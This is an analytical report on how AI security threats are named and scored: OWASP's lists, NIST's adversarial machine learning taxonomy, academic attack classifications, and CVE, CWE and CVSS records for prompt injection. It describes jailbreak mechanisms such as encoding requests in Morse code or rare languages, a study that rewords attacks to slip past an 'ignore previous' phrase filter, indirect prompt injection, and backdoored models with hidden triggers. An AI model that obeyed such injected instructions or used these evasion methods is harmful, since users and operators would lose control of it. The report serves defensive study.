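OWASP also publishes the *AI Exchange*, a free 384-page guide to AI security with its own names for threats. The guide's *Input threats* chapter has separate entries for model exfiltration and AI resource exhaustion, while the LLM list puts both under Unbounded Consumption. A company that follows the guide would therefore record two kinds of threat where a company that follows the list would record one, even though both use OWASP's terms.

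OWASP addresses this with an appendix to the 2026 edition that matches the list's ten risks to nine other frameworks. Three of the nine also come from OWASP: the agentic list, a guide to data security for generative AI, and a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The appendix cites a fixed version of each framework, so readers can check exactly what it refers to, but it will go out of date, perhaps soon, since ATLAS has monthly releases. CVE's founders wanted to spare separate organisations the need for such translation tables, but OWASP needs them even for its own publications.

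Separate lists can be useful. The AI Exchange can include detail that would make a top ten useless for beginners, and the OWASP web list has coexisted with the much longer ASVS for years. But the ASVS gives testable requirements for web applications, while the AI publications overlap in the threats they name. OWASP could keep all the AI publications and use the same name for model theft in each.

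### Sponsors, grades and certificates

According to Respan, OWASP's publications have no legal force of their own, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, and they appear in procurement questionnaires, audit findings and companies' engineering standards. The 2026 edition had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours.

Security vendors are closely involved. In a September press release, OWASP (2026) announced the new edition and four new corporate sponsors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. The release also promoted an expanded directory of AI security products and included endorsements from Palo Alto Networks and Zenity, the company behind many of the agent techniques in ATLAS. Wilson also works for a security vendor, Exabeam, as its chief AI and product officer.

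These connections are less worrying because the list doesn't tell readers to buy a particular kind of product. OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit what it can do when they succeed. A company can do much of this by removing permissions, without buying anything. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, told ReversingLabs that a developer following the list should spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. That advice serves FusionAuth's interests but not those of companies that sell prompt filters.

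Vendors have still turned the entries into selling points. SafePrompt, which checks prompts before they reach a model, claims to implement OWASP's recommended mitigations for prompt injection "through a single API call". Such a check can't remove the model's permission to delete files or send money, and OWASP now puts limits on such permissions first. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) presents Akamai's firewall for AI alongside a summary of the new list.

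Respan sells software that attacks a customer's agent, labels the findings with OWASP and ATLAS identifiers, and assigns a letter grade that can automatically block a release. Respan rightly warns that a conversation with an agent can't test everything. Checking for a poisoned model or a compromised supplier requires access to the development process, and the company tells customers to report such categories as untested rather than passed. However, a manager who receives a B may not read that warning.

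None of this is as rigid as the payment card industry's use of the web list, which made particular entries compulsory for years. The frequent changes to the LLM list may discourage such requirements, because a contract that required protection against "LLM06" would have changed meaning in August. The AI Exchange has gone further towards formal rules. OWASP says the Exchange shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act, and advertises it as having the "first and only AI security certification". A threat name in such a standard will be much harder to revise than one on the LLM list, which OWASP has replaced twice since 2023.

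### A scanner, four servers and a clean score

Good results on tests organised by OWASP's categories can mean little. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat*, Maiorano (2026) set out to find which defence was responsible for which result. Existing tools that simulate attacks tend to give one total for coverage, so a company could get a good total from a single filter without knowing which other defences it lacked.

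Maiorano built four small imitation AI services. The first had no defences. The second had only a phrase filter, which refused requests that matched any of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous". The third had only usage limits: a cap on the length of replies, a single permitted model, and a maximum of five requests per second from each address. The fourth had both the filter and the limits, required a login to see the list of tools, and removed passwords and personal data from prompts and replies.

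A scanner then ran 17 test attacks against each service. Maiorano had fixed the attacks in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. One attack could produce several findings because the scanner tried it at several addresses on the same service. The categories come from the 2025 edition.

| Category | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
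| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total findings | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The second column shows that a single total is misleading, because the phrase filter eliminated every finding in two categories and none in the other three. Only the service with all the defences had no findings for excessive agency, because it was the only one that required a login to see the list of tools.

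In the third column, the service with usage limits had no filter, so prompt injections should have got through, yet the scanner found none. Maiorano explains that the limit on requests interrupted the attacks on sensitive information before they reached the step that would have leaked it. Something similar probably happened with prompt injection. The limit stopped a scanner that sent requests quickly, but an attacker who waited a second between attempts might have succeeded. Most of the apparent coverage in that column may therefore be due to the scanner's speed.

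Maiorano next tested whether the defences still worked against reworded attacks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates, 300 in all, keeping the intent but avoiding words that might trigger the phrase filter. The share of attacks that the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for prompt injection and 25 for system prompt leakage. The usage limits blocked as many as before, because they don't depend on a request's content.

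In a further test, Maiorano replaced the imitation service behind the phrase filter with the same Gemini model. The filter and model together blocked the same share of attacks as the filter alone, so the model's safety training added no measurable protection. Maiorano does not generalise from this to other models, and a test of one model in one configuration would be weak evidence for doing so.

The drops of 15 and 25 points are specific to a deliberately simple filter. Commercial filters may do better, but Maiorano did not test any. Maiorano also couldn't compare the scanner with commercial tools that simulate attacks, because their makers don't publish results by category. The imitation services leaked information by design, so the counts don't measure how often a real application would fail. But anyone who advertises a score on these categories could use the same method by rewording the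 attacks, running the test again and publishing both results.

Even then, the score would cover only five of the ten categories. Maiorano did not test supply chains, poisoning, output handling, search systems or misinformation, because each would have required a different kind of test service. The study also used the 2025 codes, and within about two months OWASP had given three of the five codes in the study to other risks. For example, Maiorano used LLM07 for leaked system prompts, but in the current edition it refers to misinformation.

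## NIST's taxonomy and academic classifications of AI attacks

Researchers were classifying attacks on machine learning long before MITRE or OWASP published lists of them. Barreno and colleagues proposed a taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), when the obvious targets were spam filters and intrusion detectors. They asked what basic ways an attacker had to make a learning system fail, whereas MITRE's ATLAS grows mainly by adding attacks that someone has observed or demonstrated.

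### Eight kinds of attack on a spam filter

The fuller version, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, has three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits mistakes that the trained system already makes.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful input accepted, while an availability attack stops people from using the system normally, usually by getting harmless input rejected.
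- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack can use any of a broad class.

Suppose a spammer wants to get the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" past a filter that classifies messages only by which words they contain and retrains regularly on new mail. The spammer first sends a harmless message using the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The filter learns to treat these words as harmless and later lets the sales pitch through. This attack is causative because it works through training, and it violates integrity because spam reaches the inbox. It is targeted if the spammer needs this exact message to get through, and indiscriminate if any of several versions would do.

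Changing the answers on the first two axes gives three other attacks, each of which can also be targeted or indiscriminate.

| | Spam gets through (integrity) | The victim loses legitimate mail (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker influences training (causative) | Send harmless mail that shares the spam's words | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
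| Attacker doesn't influence training (exploratory) | Replace telltale words with synonyms | Send a huge spam run in the victim's name, so that bounces and angry replies bury real mail |

Designers can use an attack's position on this grid to decide where to defend. Checking the training data could stop the watch trick, but it wouldn't stop attacks that use synonyms.

The axes also help to make sense of mathematical results. Barreno and colleagues cite Kearns and Li's proof that an attacker who controls a share β of the training data can in general prevent a system from achieving an error rate of ε or lower once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a permitted error rate of 5%, that is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8% of the data. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides by a NIST computer scientist, gives a far smaller figure for poisoning that causes failures, about 0.001% of the data.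 The two figures are compatible because an attacker who needs a model to fail only on a few chosen inputs can leave its overall error rate almost unchanged.

### Predicting an attack from a gap

When Barreno and colleagues placed published attacks on their grid, they found almost nothing under exploratory availability except ordinary attacks that overload a service. They suspected that attackers with no control over training had easier ways to cause disruption. But they also described a possible attack on the learning component. Some spam filters had begun to analyse images, which took much longer than analysing text, so an attacker could send many images to delay or even block everyone's mail.

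*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy, lists such attacks as "energy-latency" attacks. Researchers have now developed them against neural networks that process images and language. In 2010, a catalogue limited to observed attacks would have had no entry for them and given designers no reason to check how long the slowest input took to process.

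The grid has two weaknesses, however. First, a cell can exist without a good attack to put in it. For example, the spam run in the victim's name doesn't make the filter err, because the bounces and complaints are genuine mail that it should deliver. Second, a grid can predict only combinations of its own axes. In 2005, Lowd and Meek published a way to reverse-engineer a classifier. Barreno and colleagues filed this under exploratory integrity, as a step towards getting spam through, because they had no category for an attacker whose goal was to copy the model.

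### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of more than ten years of research, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The possible goals include privacy violations. Knowledge has four parts: the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the system measures), the learning algorithm, and the trained model's parameters. The attacker knows all four in a white-box attack, some in a grey-box attack, and none exactly in a black-box attack.

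Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. For example, some malware detectors analyse a program's code, while others monitor what the program does when it runs. Adding code that never runs may mislead the first kind but can't affect the second, so an attacker has to find out which kind is in use. An attacker's capability also has practical limits, because malware must still work after it is disguised.

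Biggio and Roli use the history of spam to argue for planning ahead. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones, and in 2005 they began putting the message in an image. Filter makers responded with software that read text in images, so spammers added random noise to the images, much as websites distort letters to keep out bots. A designer who only reacts to the latest trick is always behind the attackers, so Biggio and Roli recommend simulating attacks before releasing a system. A classification derived from principles is most useful here because it helps the designer decide which attacks to simulate.

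### How NIST divides the field

NIST drafted a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2019, based on earlier surveys. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) published the first edition of the current series, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in January of that year, and the second edition followed in March 2025. Both editions divide AI into predictive systems, which classify or estimate, and generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. Within each category, NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during training or once the system is in use.

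| Attacker's goal (2025 edition) | Example against predictive AI | Example against generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: disrupt other people's use | Send inputs that take unusually long to process | Hide an instruction that makes the model do a long task before it answers |
| Integrity: cause wrong output | Alter malware so that a detector accepts it | Make an assistant summarise a document falsely |
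| Privacy: obtain restricted information | Find out whether a person's record was in the training data | Make an e-mail assistant forward private messages |
| Misuse: get around limits on what the system may produce | Not a category | Jailbreak a chatbot |

Neither Barreno and colleagues nor Biggio and Roli had a category for misuse. They had little reason to include one, because their examples were systems like spam filters, which contain no dangerous knowledge for a user to extract. Even taxonomies built from principles need new categories when the technology changes.

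NIST calls prompt injection direct when the attacker is the system's main user and indirect when the attacker is a third party, in which case the user is often the victim. The distinction matters for defence because a company can ban a user who keeps attacking its chatbot, but banning the user makes no sense if the instruction came from a third party's web page.

NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. But it also lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, because an attacker can hide a jailbreak in a document. The word therefore describes an attack's purpose, whether the attack reaches the model by a direct or an indirect route.

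The 2025 edition adopts an explanation from earlier research for why manually written jailbreaks work. One cause is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker sets one aim against the other, for example by telling the model to begin its reply by agreeing. Another cause is mismatched generalisation, in which the model can process more languages and codes than its safety training covered. A request that the model would refuse in plain English may therefore succeed in Morse code or a less common language.

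Like Barreno's grid, this explanation helps testers think of attacks before anyone reports them, since they can try any code the model can interpret. It doesn't organise every jailbreak, though. NIST has separate headings for attacks found by a search program and attacks written by another AI model. Those headings describe how the attacker found the input, but not why it worked.

### From the 2024 edition to the 2025 edition

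The first edition already listed abuse as a fourth goal of attacks on generative AI, alongside availability, integrity and privacy. The second edition reworked that goal as misuse. It also added sections on agents, benchmarks, and real-world evasion and poisoning. It dropped sections on the dilemma between open and closed models and on flaws in loading model files that can let an attacker run code.

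The part on agents is only two paragraphs long and describes research on their security as in its early stages. That description was fair in March 2025, but within a year researchers were attacking OpenClaw, and MITRE was moving ATLAS to monthly releases. Vassilev describes NIST's taxonomy as "maintained annually", although NIST's page for the 2025 edition lists no successor.

The most practical change was an index that gives attacks identifiers, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection. NIST expected it to help practitioners communicate efficiently and consistently. The index has 23 identifiers for particular attacks, but NIST did not assign them consistently. Prompt injection has the same number under all four attacker goals, while model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has separate numbers for availability, integrity and the supply chain. The supply chain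 is a fifth heading beside the four goals, although it is a means of attack rather than a goal.

The index doesn't fully match the text either. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the theft of generative models but index model extraction only under predictive AI. They also use two numbers in the text, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, that are missing from the index. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged on its page for the edition that there was an error on the page where the index begins, and left the correction to a future revision.

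These are small faults in a reference document, but they would matter more in a product. Vassilev's slides call the taxonomy a "foundational standard" and list "building compliance-checking products" among the uses of the index. In the document itself, NIST says its guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard. If companies build such products, NIST will find it harder to merge the three numbers for model poisoning, because customers' records will refer to them.

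### What NIST concedes about defences

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many defences work poorly. Cryptographers can prove that some methods are secure under certain conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore adopt defences that seem to work, and later attacks often break them. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences. The more durable defences have drawbacks. Adversarial training, for example, teaches a model using altered inputs with their correct labels, but it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs.

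Some of the limits are mathematical. According to one result that NIST cites, if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore can't rule out an attack. In the slides, Vassilev concludes that such results make security "intractable". The 2025 edition is more measured and convincing on this point. A proof that a prompt exists doesn't show that an attacker can find it easily, and testing can raise the effort an attack requires.

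For prompt injection, NIST advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed, much as OWASP did in 2026. For instance, a designer can use several models with different permissions, so that the one that reads untrusted web pages can't send e-mail. But NIST deliberately doesn't cover how an organisation should weigh these risks when deciding whether to use a system, and its taxonomy has no equivalent of a CVSS score or an OWASP rank.

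### Two newer schemes and the reasons for them

In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) responded to the complexity of NIST's taxonomy by writing a simpler guide for the Japan AI Safety Institute, meant for security staff without AI expertise. They complain that NIST sorts attacks by type of system and by goal, and so describes the same attack in several places. Their guide sorts attacks into 11 types by technical method and links each type to its possible effects, such as leaked information or exhausted resources. It also covers attacks they found missing from NIST's taxonomy, including one they call adversarial fine-tuning. NIST does mention attackers who retrain a model to remove its refusals, but gives this no identifier.

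The guide is easier to take in, but sorting by method didn't remove every overlap. Its 11 types include model extraction, which is named for what the attacker gets rather than the method used, and Rowhammer, a way of corrupting computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it. Kiribuchi and colleagues match both to NIST's single entry for model extraction, so an attack that used Rowhammer to copy a model could belong under either type.

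Cisco, which sells networking and security products, instead criticizes existing frameworks for each covering only part of the problem (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*). Most treat attacks on AI separately from harmful content, though an attacker may combine the two, for example by using one prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data. Cisco's scheme has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. It lists each technique under one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many techniques serve several.

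Cisco's report rates the main frameworks on seven points, such as coverage of supply chains. Cisco's own framework gets "Yes" on all seven, and no other framework gets more than one. At least one rating looks wrong. The report, published in December 2025, gives ATLAS a "No" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents through their tools to ATLAS three months earlier. Two of the six people who wrote NIST's 2025 edition also worked at Cisco, so the company must have had a way to suggest improvements to the existing taxonomy. It may have wanted faster changes or a broader scope than NIST would accept, but a security vendor also benefits from having its own framework.

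### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much academic work assumes an attacker who uses gradients. A gradient shows how to change each part of an input to move the model's answer the most, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that actual attackers use much simpler tactics. Four of the six researchers worked at security companies or at Meta, so they had some view of attacks outside the laboratory.

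One of their cases concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector sent pages it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers identified 100 on which attackers had tried to mislead the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using mathematical optimisation.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but the sample leaves out the most successful attacks, because a page that fooled the detector completely would have passed as safe and never reached the analysts. Other cases are consistent with the phishing study, however. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, with methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a later $2.5 million fraud case, prosecutors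 said a man had used wigs.

The argument is especially strong for systems that look for intruders in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally can't see such a model's parameters or send it test queries, and that changing one property of the traffic often affects others. Both this paper and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) repeat that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but they rely on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so they don't confirm it independently.

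*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) extends the objection to ATLAS. It reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's collection, and finds that in some, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to attack it.

The usual reply is that white-box attackers are meant to test a model, not to predict what real attackers will be like. If a model withstands an attacker who knows everything, it should withstand one who knows less. Barreno and colleagues chose to overestimate attackers, and Biggio and Roli use white-box attacks to estimate the worst damage a system could suffer. The history of failed defences also supports testing against strong attackers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that a decade of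 research produced little measurable progress partly because researchers did not evaluate defences rigorously enough, and that work on language models risks repeating the mistake. On their account, testing against weaker attackers would make the problem worse.

Attackers can also get similar results without the model's parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes and keep the ones that work best. NIST reports that recent methods can evade a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. For language models, an attacker can compute gradients on a model whose parameters are public and try the resulting text on a closed model, where it sometimes also works. These sources show that such attacks are feasible, but not that criminals use them when a simpler method, such as blurring a logo, is enough.

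The dispute is therefore mostly about where to spend money. A company with a phishing detector should probably test it against cropped and blurred pages before paying for protection against gradient-based attacks. The taxonomies can describe both kinds of attack, since blurring a logo is an exploratory integrity attack by someone who knows little about the model. NIST has also taken the criticism into account. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and NIST's 2025 edition, which presents the phishing case in its new part on real-world evasion.

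### More taxonomies than users?

Another objection is that new taxonomies appear faster than anyone adopts them. The taxonomies' own introductions give this some support. NIST's 2025 edition set out to unify existing work. Within three months, Kiribuchi and colleagues found that edition too complex, and by December Cisco was describing a "fragmented landscape" and introducing another framework. Kiribuchi and colleagues discuss ten academic surveys and four practical frameworks before introducing their own scheme, so anyone choosing a vocabulary in 2025 had at least fourteen to consider.

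The basic distinctions in AI attack taxonomies have lasted better than the lists of attacks. In work that began in 2006, Barreno's group separated attacks on training ("causative") from attacks on a trained system ("exploratory"), and attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. NIST still used both distinctions in 2025, though the names for the first had changed. By 2017, Biggio and Roli were noting that most people called causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory attacks "evasion".

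Biggio and Roli warn that researchers use the word "targeted" in two ways. Some call an attack targeted if it goes after a particular input or user, others if it makes the model give a particular wrong answer. NIST's taxonomy, which is supposed to standardise terms, uses both meanings. In its section on evasion, a targeted attack is one that produces an answer of the attacker's choice, while in its section on poisoning it is one that affects a few chosen inputs.

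To test whether a taxonomy works as a shared language, researchers could give several analysts the same incident reports and compare the labels they choose independently, as researchers did with CVSS scores. Counting taxonomies can't show this. Analysts using NIST's index would probably disagree on some reports. If a hidden instruction makes an e-mail assistant forward private messages, one analyst could choose NISTAML.015 (indirect prompt injection) and another NISTAML.039 (compromising connected resources). Both would be following the taxonomy correctly, but someone who counted incidents by identifier would record two different attacks.

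## AI flaws in the systems built for software bugs

Some AI flaws fit CVE easily. CVE-2023-25661 is a flaw in TensorFlow, a free software library for building machine-learning models. An attacker could crash a program that used the library by sending it a malformed input. The flaw affected specific versions of one product, and the product's developers fixed it in an update, so a company can find it with a scanner and remove it.

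Suppose a researcher finds a paragraph that gets chatbots from five companies to give instructions for making a weapon. The paragraph may work on every version of all five models, and on others nobody has tried, so a list of affected versions would be of little use. There is no complete fix, since a model that has learned to refuse this paragraph may still comply with a reworded one. It is also unclear who is responsible for the problem. A shop that runs its customer service on one of the models might reasonably think that the report should go to the model's supplier. If each of the five companies issued its own CVE number, one jailbreak would have five names, which is the confusion that CVE's founders set out to end.

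Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible character could mislead their commercial language systems. They got little response, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

In their position paper *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer and colleagues expect the existing methods to fail for AI, partly because nearly every model shares the same weaknesses. Another reason is that reproducing a reported attack may require the model or its training data, and companies often want to keep both secret. The paper therefore proposes that an independent body receive the report, confirm that the attack also works on a substitute model, and publish the flaw as found in the substitute. The owner of the original model would stay anonymous.

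It can also be unclear who should fix a weakness, because the weakness can come from the training data, a pre-trained model that a developer downloaded, or ordinary code. The source is even harder to find in an agent assembled from several models.

The last difficulty is deciding what a report should include. Researchers can't yet say which details determine whether an attack on one system would work on another. For example, an evasion attack that requires a copy of the test data threatens only systems whose test data an attacker can get. CVE's founders asked for as little information as possible, but Bieringer and colleagues want reports to describe the system's intended and actual use, its supply chain, its defences and how long it has been on the market. They concede that this looks bureaucratic.

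Confidentiality seems the weakest of these points. CVE has always covered programs whose source code is secret, and a record doesn't have to let readers reproduce the flaw. Readers can act on a short CVE record because the remedy is usually to install an update. A short record is inadequate when there is no update, because readers then need much more detail to work out whether the attack would succeed against their own system and how to contain it.

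### Who gets the CVE number

The CVE programme set up an AI working group in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE numbers. The draft covered prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads a model file. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members wanted the playbook to distinguish vulnerabilities clearly from weaknesses and exploits.

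NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for this view. It proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and the problem must be specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that nearly all attacks fail both tests. For example, if an attacker copies a model by sending it millions of queries, the model has answered each query as designed, and the fault lies with the service that allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail.

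NVIDIA compares prompt injection to SQL injection, where the database works correctly and the application is at fault for passing on a dangerous command. The comparison is only partly right, because application developers have no equally reliable defence against prompt injection. They can still limit what the model can do after an injection, so a CVE number for the application at least goes to someone who can reduce the harm.

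NVIDIA allows one exception, for models whose training someone has poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes their behaviour. Such a model is a particular file that people can identify and delete. A CVE number might help them do that, although NVIDIA thinks checking where models come from would often work better. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for extending CVE to backdoored models and poisoned datasets, because the programme has so far covered vulnerabilities but not malicious components.

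Jailbreaks remain outside these systems on either view, because the attacker may not have stolen data, altered anything or interrupted a service, and so may not have broken any security guarantee. Companies make the same division in their disclosure policies, which set out how outsiders can report flaws and which reports the company will accept. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% of vendors had no channel for reports and only 18% addressed AI risks explicitly. Where policies took a position, 90% accepted reports of model extraction and 71% accepted prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks and 17% accepted hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

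These exclusions matter because most of the 320 public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors concerned content safety, the area where companies were least willing to accept reports. Companies may have good reasons, since paying for every false statement a chatbot makes would be absurd. But an organisation without an established disclosure process may also prefer not to learn about its AI flaws, because they attract more attention than many ordinary bugs, according to participants in a workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023).

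### Prompt injection in the CVE list

CVE already contains prompt injections, and CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, has entries to describe them. CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly check a generative model's output. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts in which the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Five of the records listed on GCVE's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* page show how companies use CWE-1427.

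| Record | Product | What the attacker can do | First fixed version | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab, a platform for developing software | Read a private discussion | 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2 | 6.4 (version 3.1) |
| CVE-2025-10875 | Salesforce's Anypoint Code Builder | Inject code | 1.11.6 | 6.5 (version 3.1) |
| CVE-2025-64318 | Salesforce's Anypoint Code Builder | Change configuration files | 1.12.1 | 5.3 (version 3.1) |
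| CVE-2025-64320 | Salesforce's Agentforce Vibes | Inject code | 3.2.0 | 6.5 (version 3.1) |
| CVE-2025-36730 | Windsurf, a code editor with an AI assistant | Give the assistant orders through a file name | None listed | 4.6 (version 4.0) |

GitLab handled the flaw much as it would have handled an ordinary bug. A researcher reported it through the company's bug bounty programme, and GitLab reserved a CVE number in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025 with the versions that customers should install. So prompt injection can go through CVE if the vendor accepts that its product is at fault and changes it.

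The quality of the records is less reassuring. CISA, which scored the three Salesforce flaws, gave CVE-2025-10875 a CVSS score of 6.5, based on limited damage to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability. That is hard to reconcile with its SSVC assessment in the same record, which rates the technical impact "total". (SSVC is a decision tree that recommends actions instead of giving scores.) CISA gave the other code injection flaw, CVE-2025-64320, identical CVSS answers, but judged that attackers could automate that attack and not the first one, though Salesforce described the two in almost the same words.

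The record for CVE-2025-64318 contains a simpler mistake that has nothing to do with AI. According to its description, the flaw affects versions before 1.12.1, but the data for automatic matching covers only versions before 1.11.6. A scanner that relied on that data would report a computer running 1.11.6 as safe.

According to the Windsurf record, the attack worked on version 1.10.7 of the editor with a model called SWE-1. The record doesn't show whether the attack would work on users who have chosen a different model, which is a more important omission for AI. CVE has a field for product versions, but the model behind an AI application can change separately from the product, and this record mentions the model only in its free text.

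Analysts may also disagree about the weakness type. According to advice that GCVE reproduces, CWE-1427 may be wrong for jailbreaks, and for prompts that include material from an outside source the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". GitLab used CWE-1427 even though it indicated in its CVSS answers that a victim has to do something before the attack works, which suggests an indirect injection. Cisco explains that MITRE has also added AI examples to older entries, including those for SQL injection and code injection. If a chatbot writes a malicious database query and the application runs it, an analyst could reasonably use the SQL injection entry. Anyone who counts AI flaws by searching for CWE-1427 will miss flaws recorded under these older entries.

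Estimates of the total therefore vary widely. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI programs to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, with one program proposing a category for each record and another criticising the choice. Roughly 2,000 of the records (1.57%) were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were conventional flaws in the software supply chain for AI, while about 670 (0.52% of all the records) involved attacks of the kind in NIST's taxonomy. Fluency Security (2025) counted four AI-related CVEs in 2024 and thirteen in the part of 2025 it covered.

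The second count used a much narrower definition and a shorter period, but those differences can hardly explain the whole gap between 17 and 670. Maugeri's programs may also have misclassified some records, and because the category is so rare, even a small error rate could make a large difference. Wrongly putting one in every 500 ordinary records into the adversarial category would account for about 250 of the 670.

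### Scoring an attack that works one time in ten

CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be "low" or "high" in version 3.1. GitLab chose "high" for its flaw. Choosing "low" and leaving the other fields unchanged would raise the score from 6.4 to 7.3 and the severity from medium to high.

Either answer can be right for a prompt injection, depending on whether the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An injection that works 10% of the time therefore has a 96% chance of working at least once in 30 attempts. Failures matter little to an attacker who can query a public chatbot all day, but one who needs a particular employee to open a particular e-mail may get only one attempt. Attempts on a real model are unlikely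 to be fully independent, but the number of attempts would still matter.

The success rate of a prompt injection can also change after the analyst has scored the flaw, whereas CVSS base metrics are meant to stay the same over time. If the developer updates the model, the same text may work more often or stop working, even if the application's code hasn't changed.

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and other established systems. The scores hardly varied between attacks, so they would help little in deciding which to address first. However, three language models supplied the ratings, which may explain some of the uniformity. Human analysts might have drawn finer distinctions or disagreed more.

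The 2025 version of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System adjusts a flaw's CVSS base score for the properties of the agent. It adds a score from 0 to 10 for features such as autonomy and tool use, halves the total, and multiplies it by a factor for the circumstances. With a factor of 1, a flaw like GitLab's, which has a base score of 6.4, would score (6.4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5.2 in an assistant that scores 4 for these features. In a highly autonomous agent that scores 9, it would score (6.4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7.7.

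It makes sense for the same flaw to score higher in an agent that can do more damage, but averaging also lowers some scores. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in a simple chatbot that scores 2 would get 5.9, although the damage it can do is unchanged. OWASP also treats unpredictable behaviour as adding risk, whereas an analyst using CVSS may lower the score because an unpredictable attack is harder to carry out. Both views are reasonable, but a company using the combined score would be applying both at once.

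In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen rate severity by how far a system departs from its creator's intentions. Their seven-step scale runs from a system that works correctly to one that follows an attacker's directions outside the limits set for it. They chose this measure because an AI system normally acts without its owner's direct control, so loss of control is a poor sign that something has gone wrong. The scale works well for a hijacked agent but is less useful for comparing a jailbroken chatbot that swears with one that explains how to make a poison.

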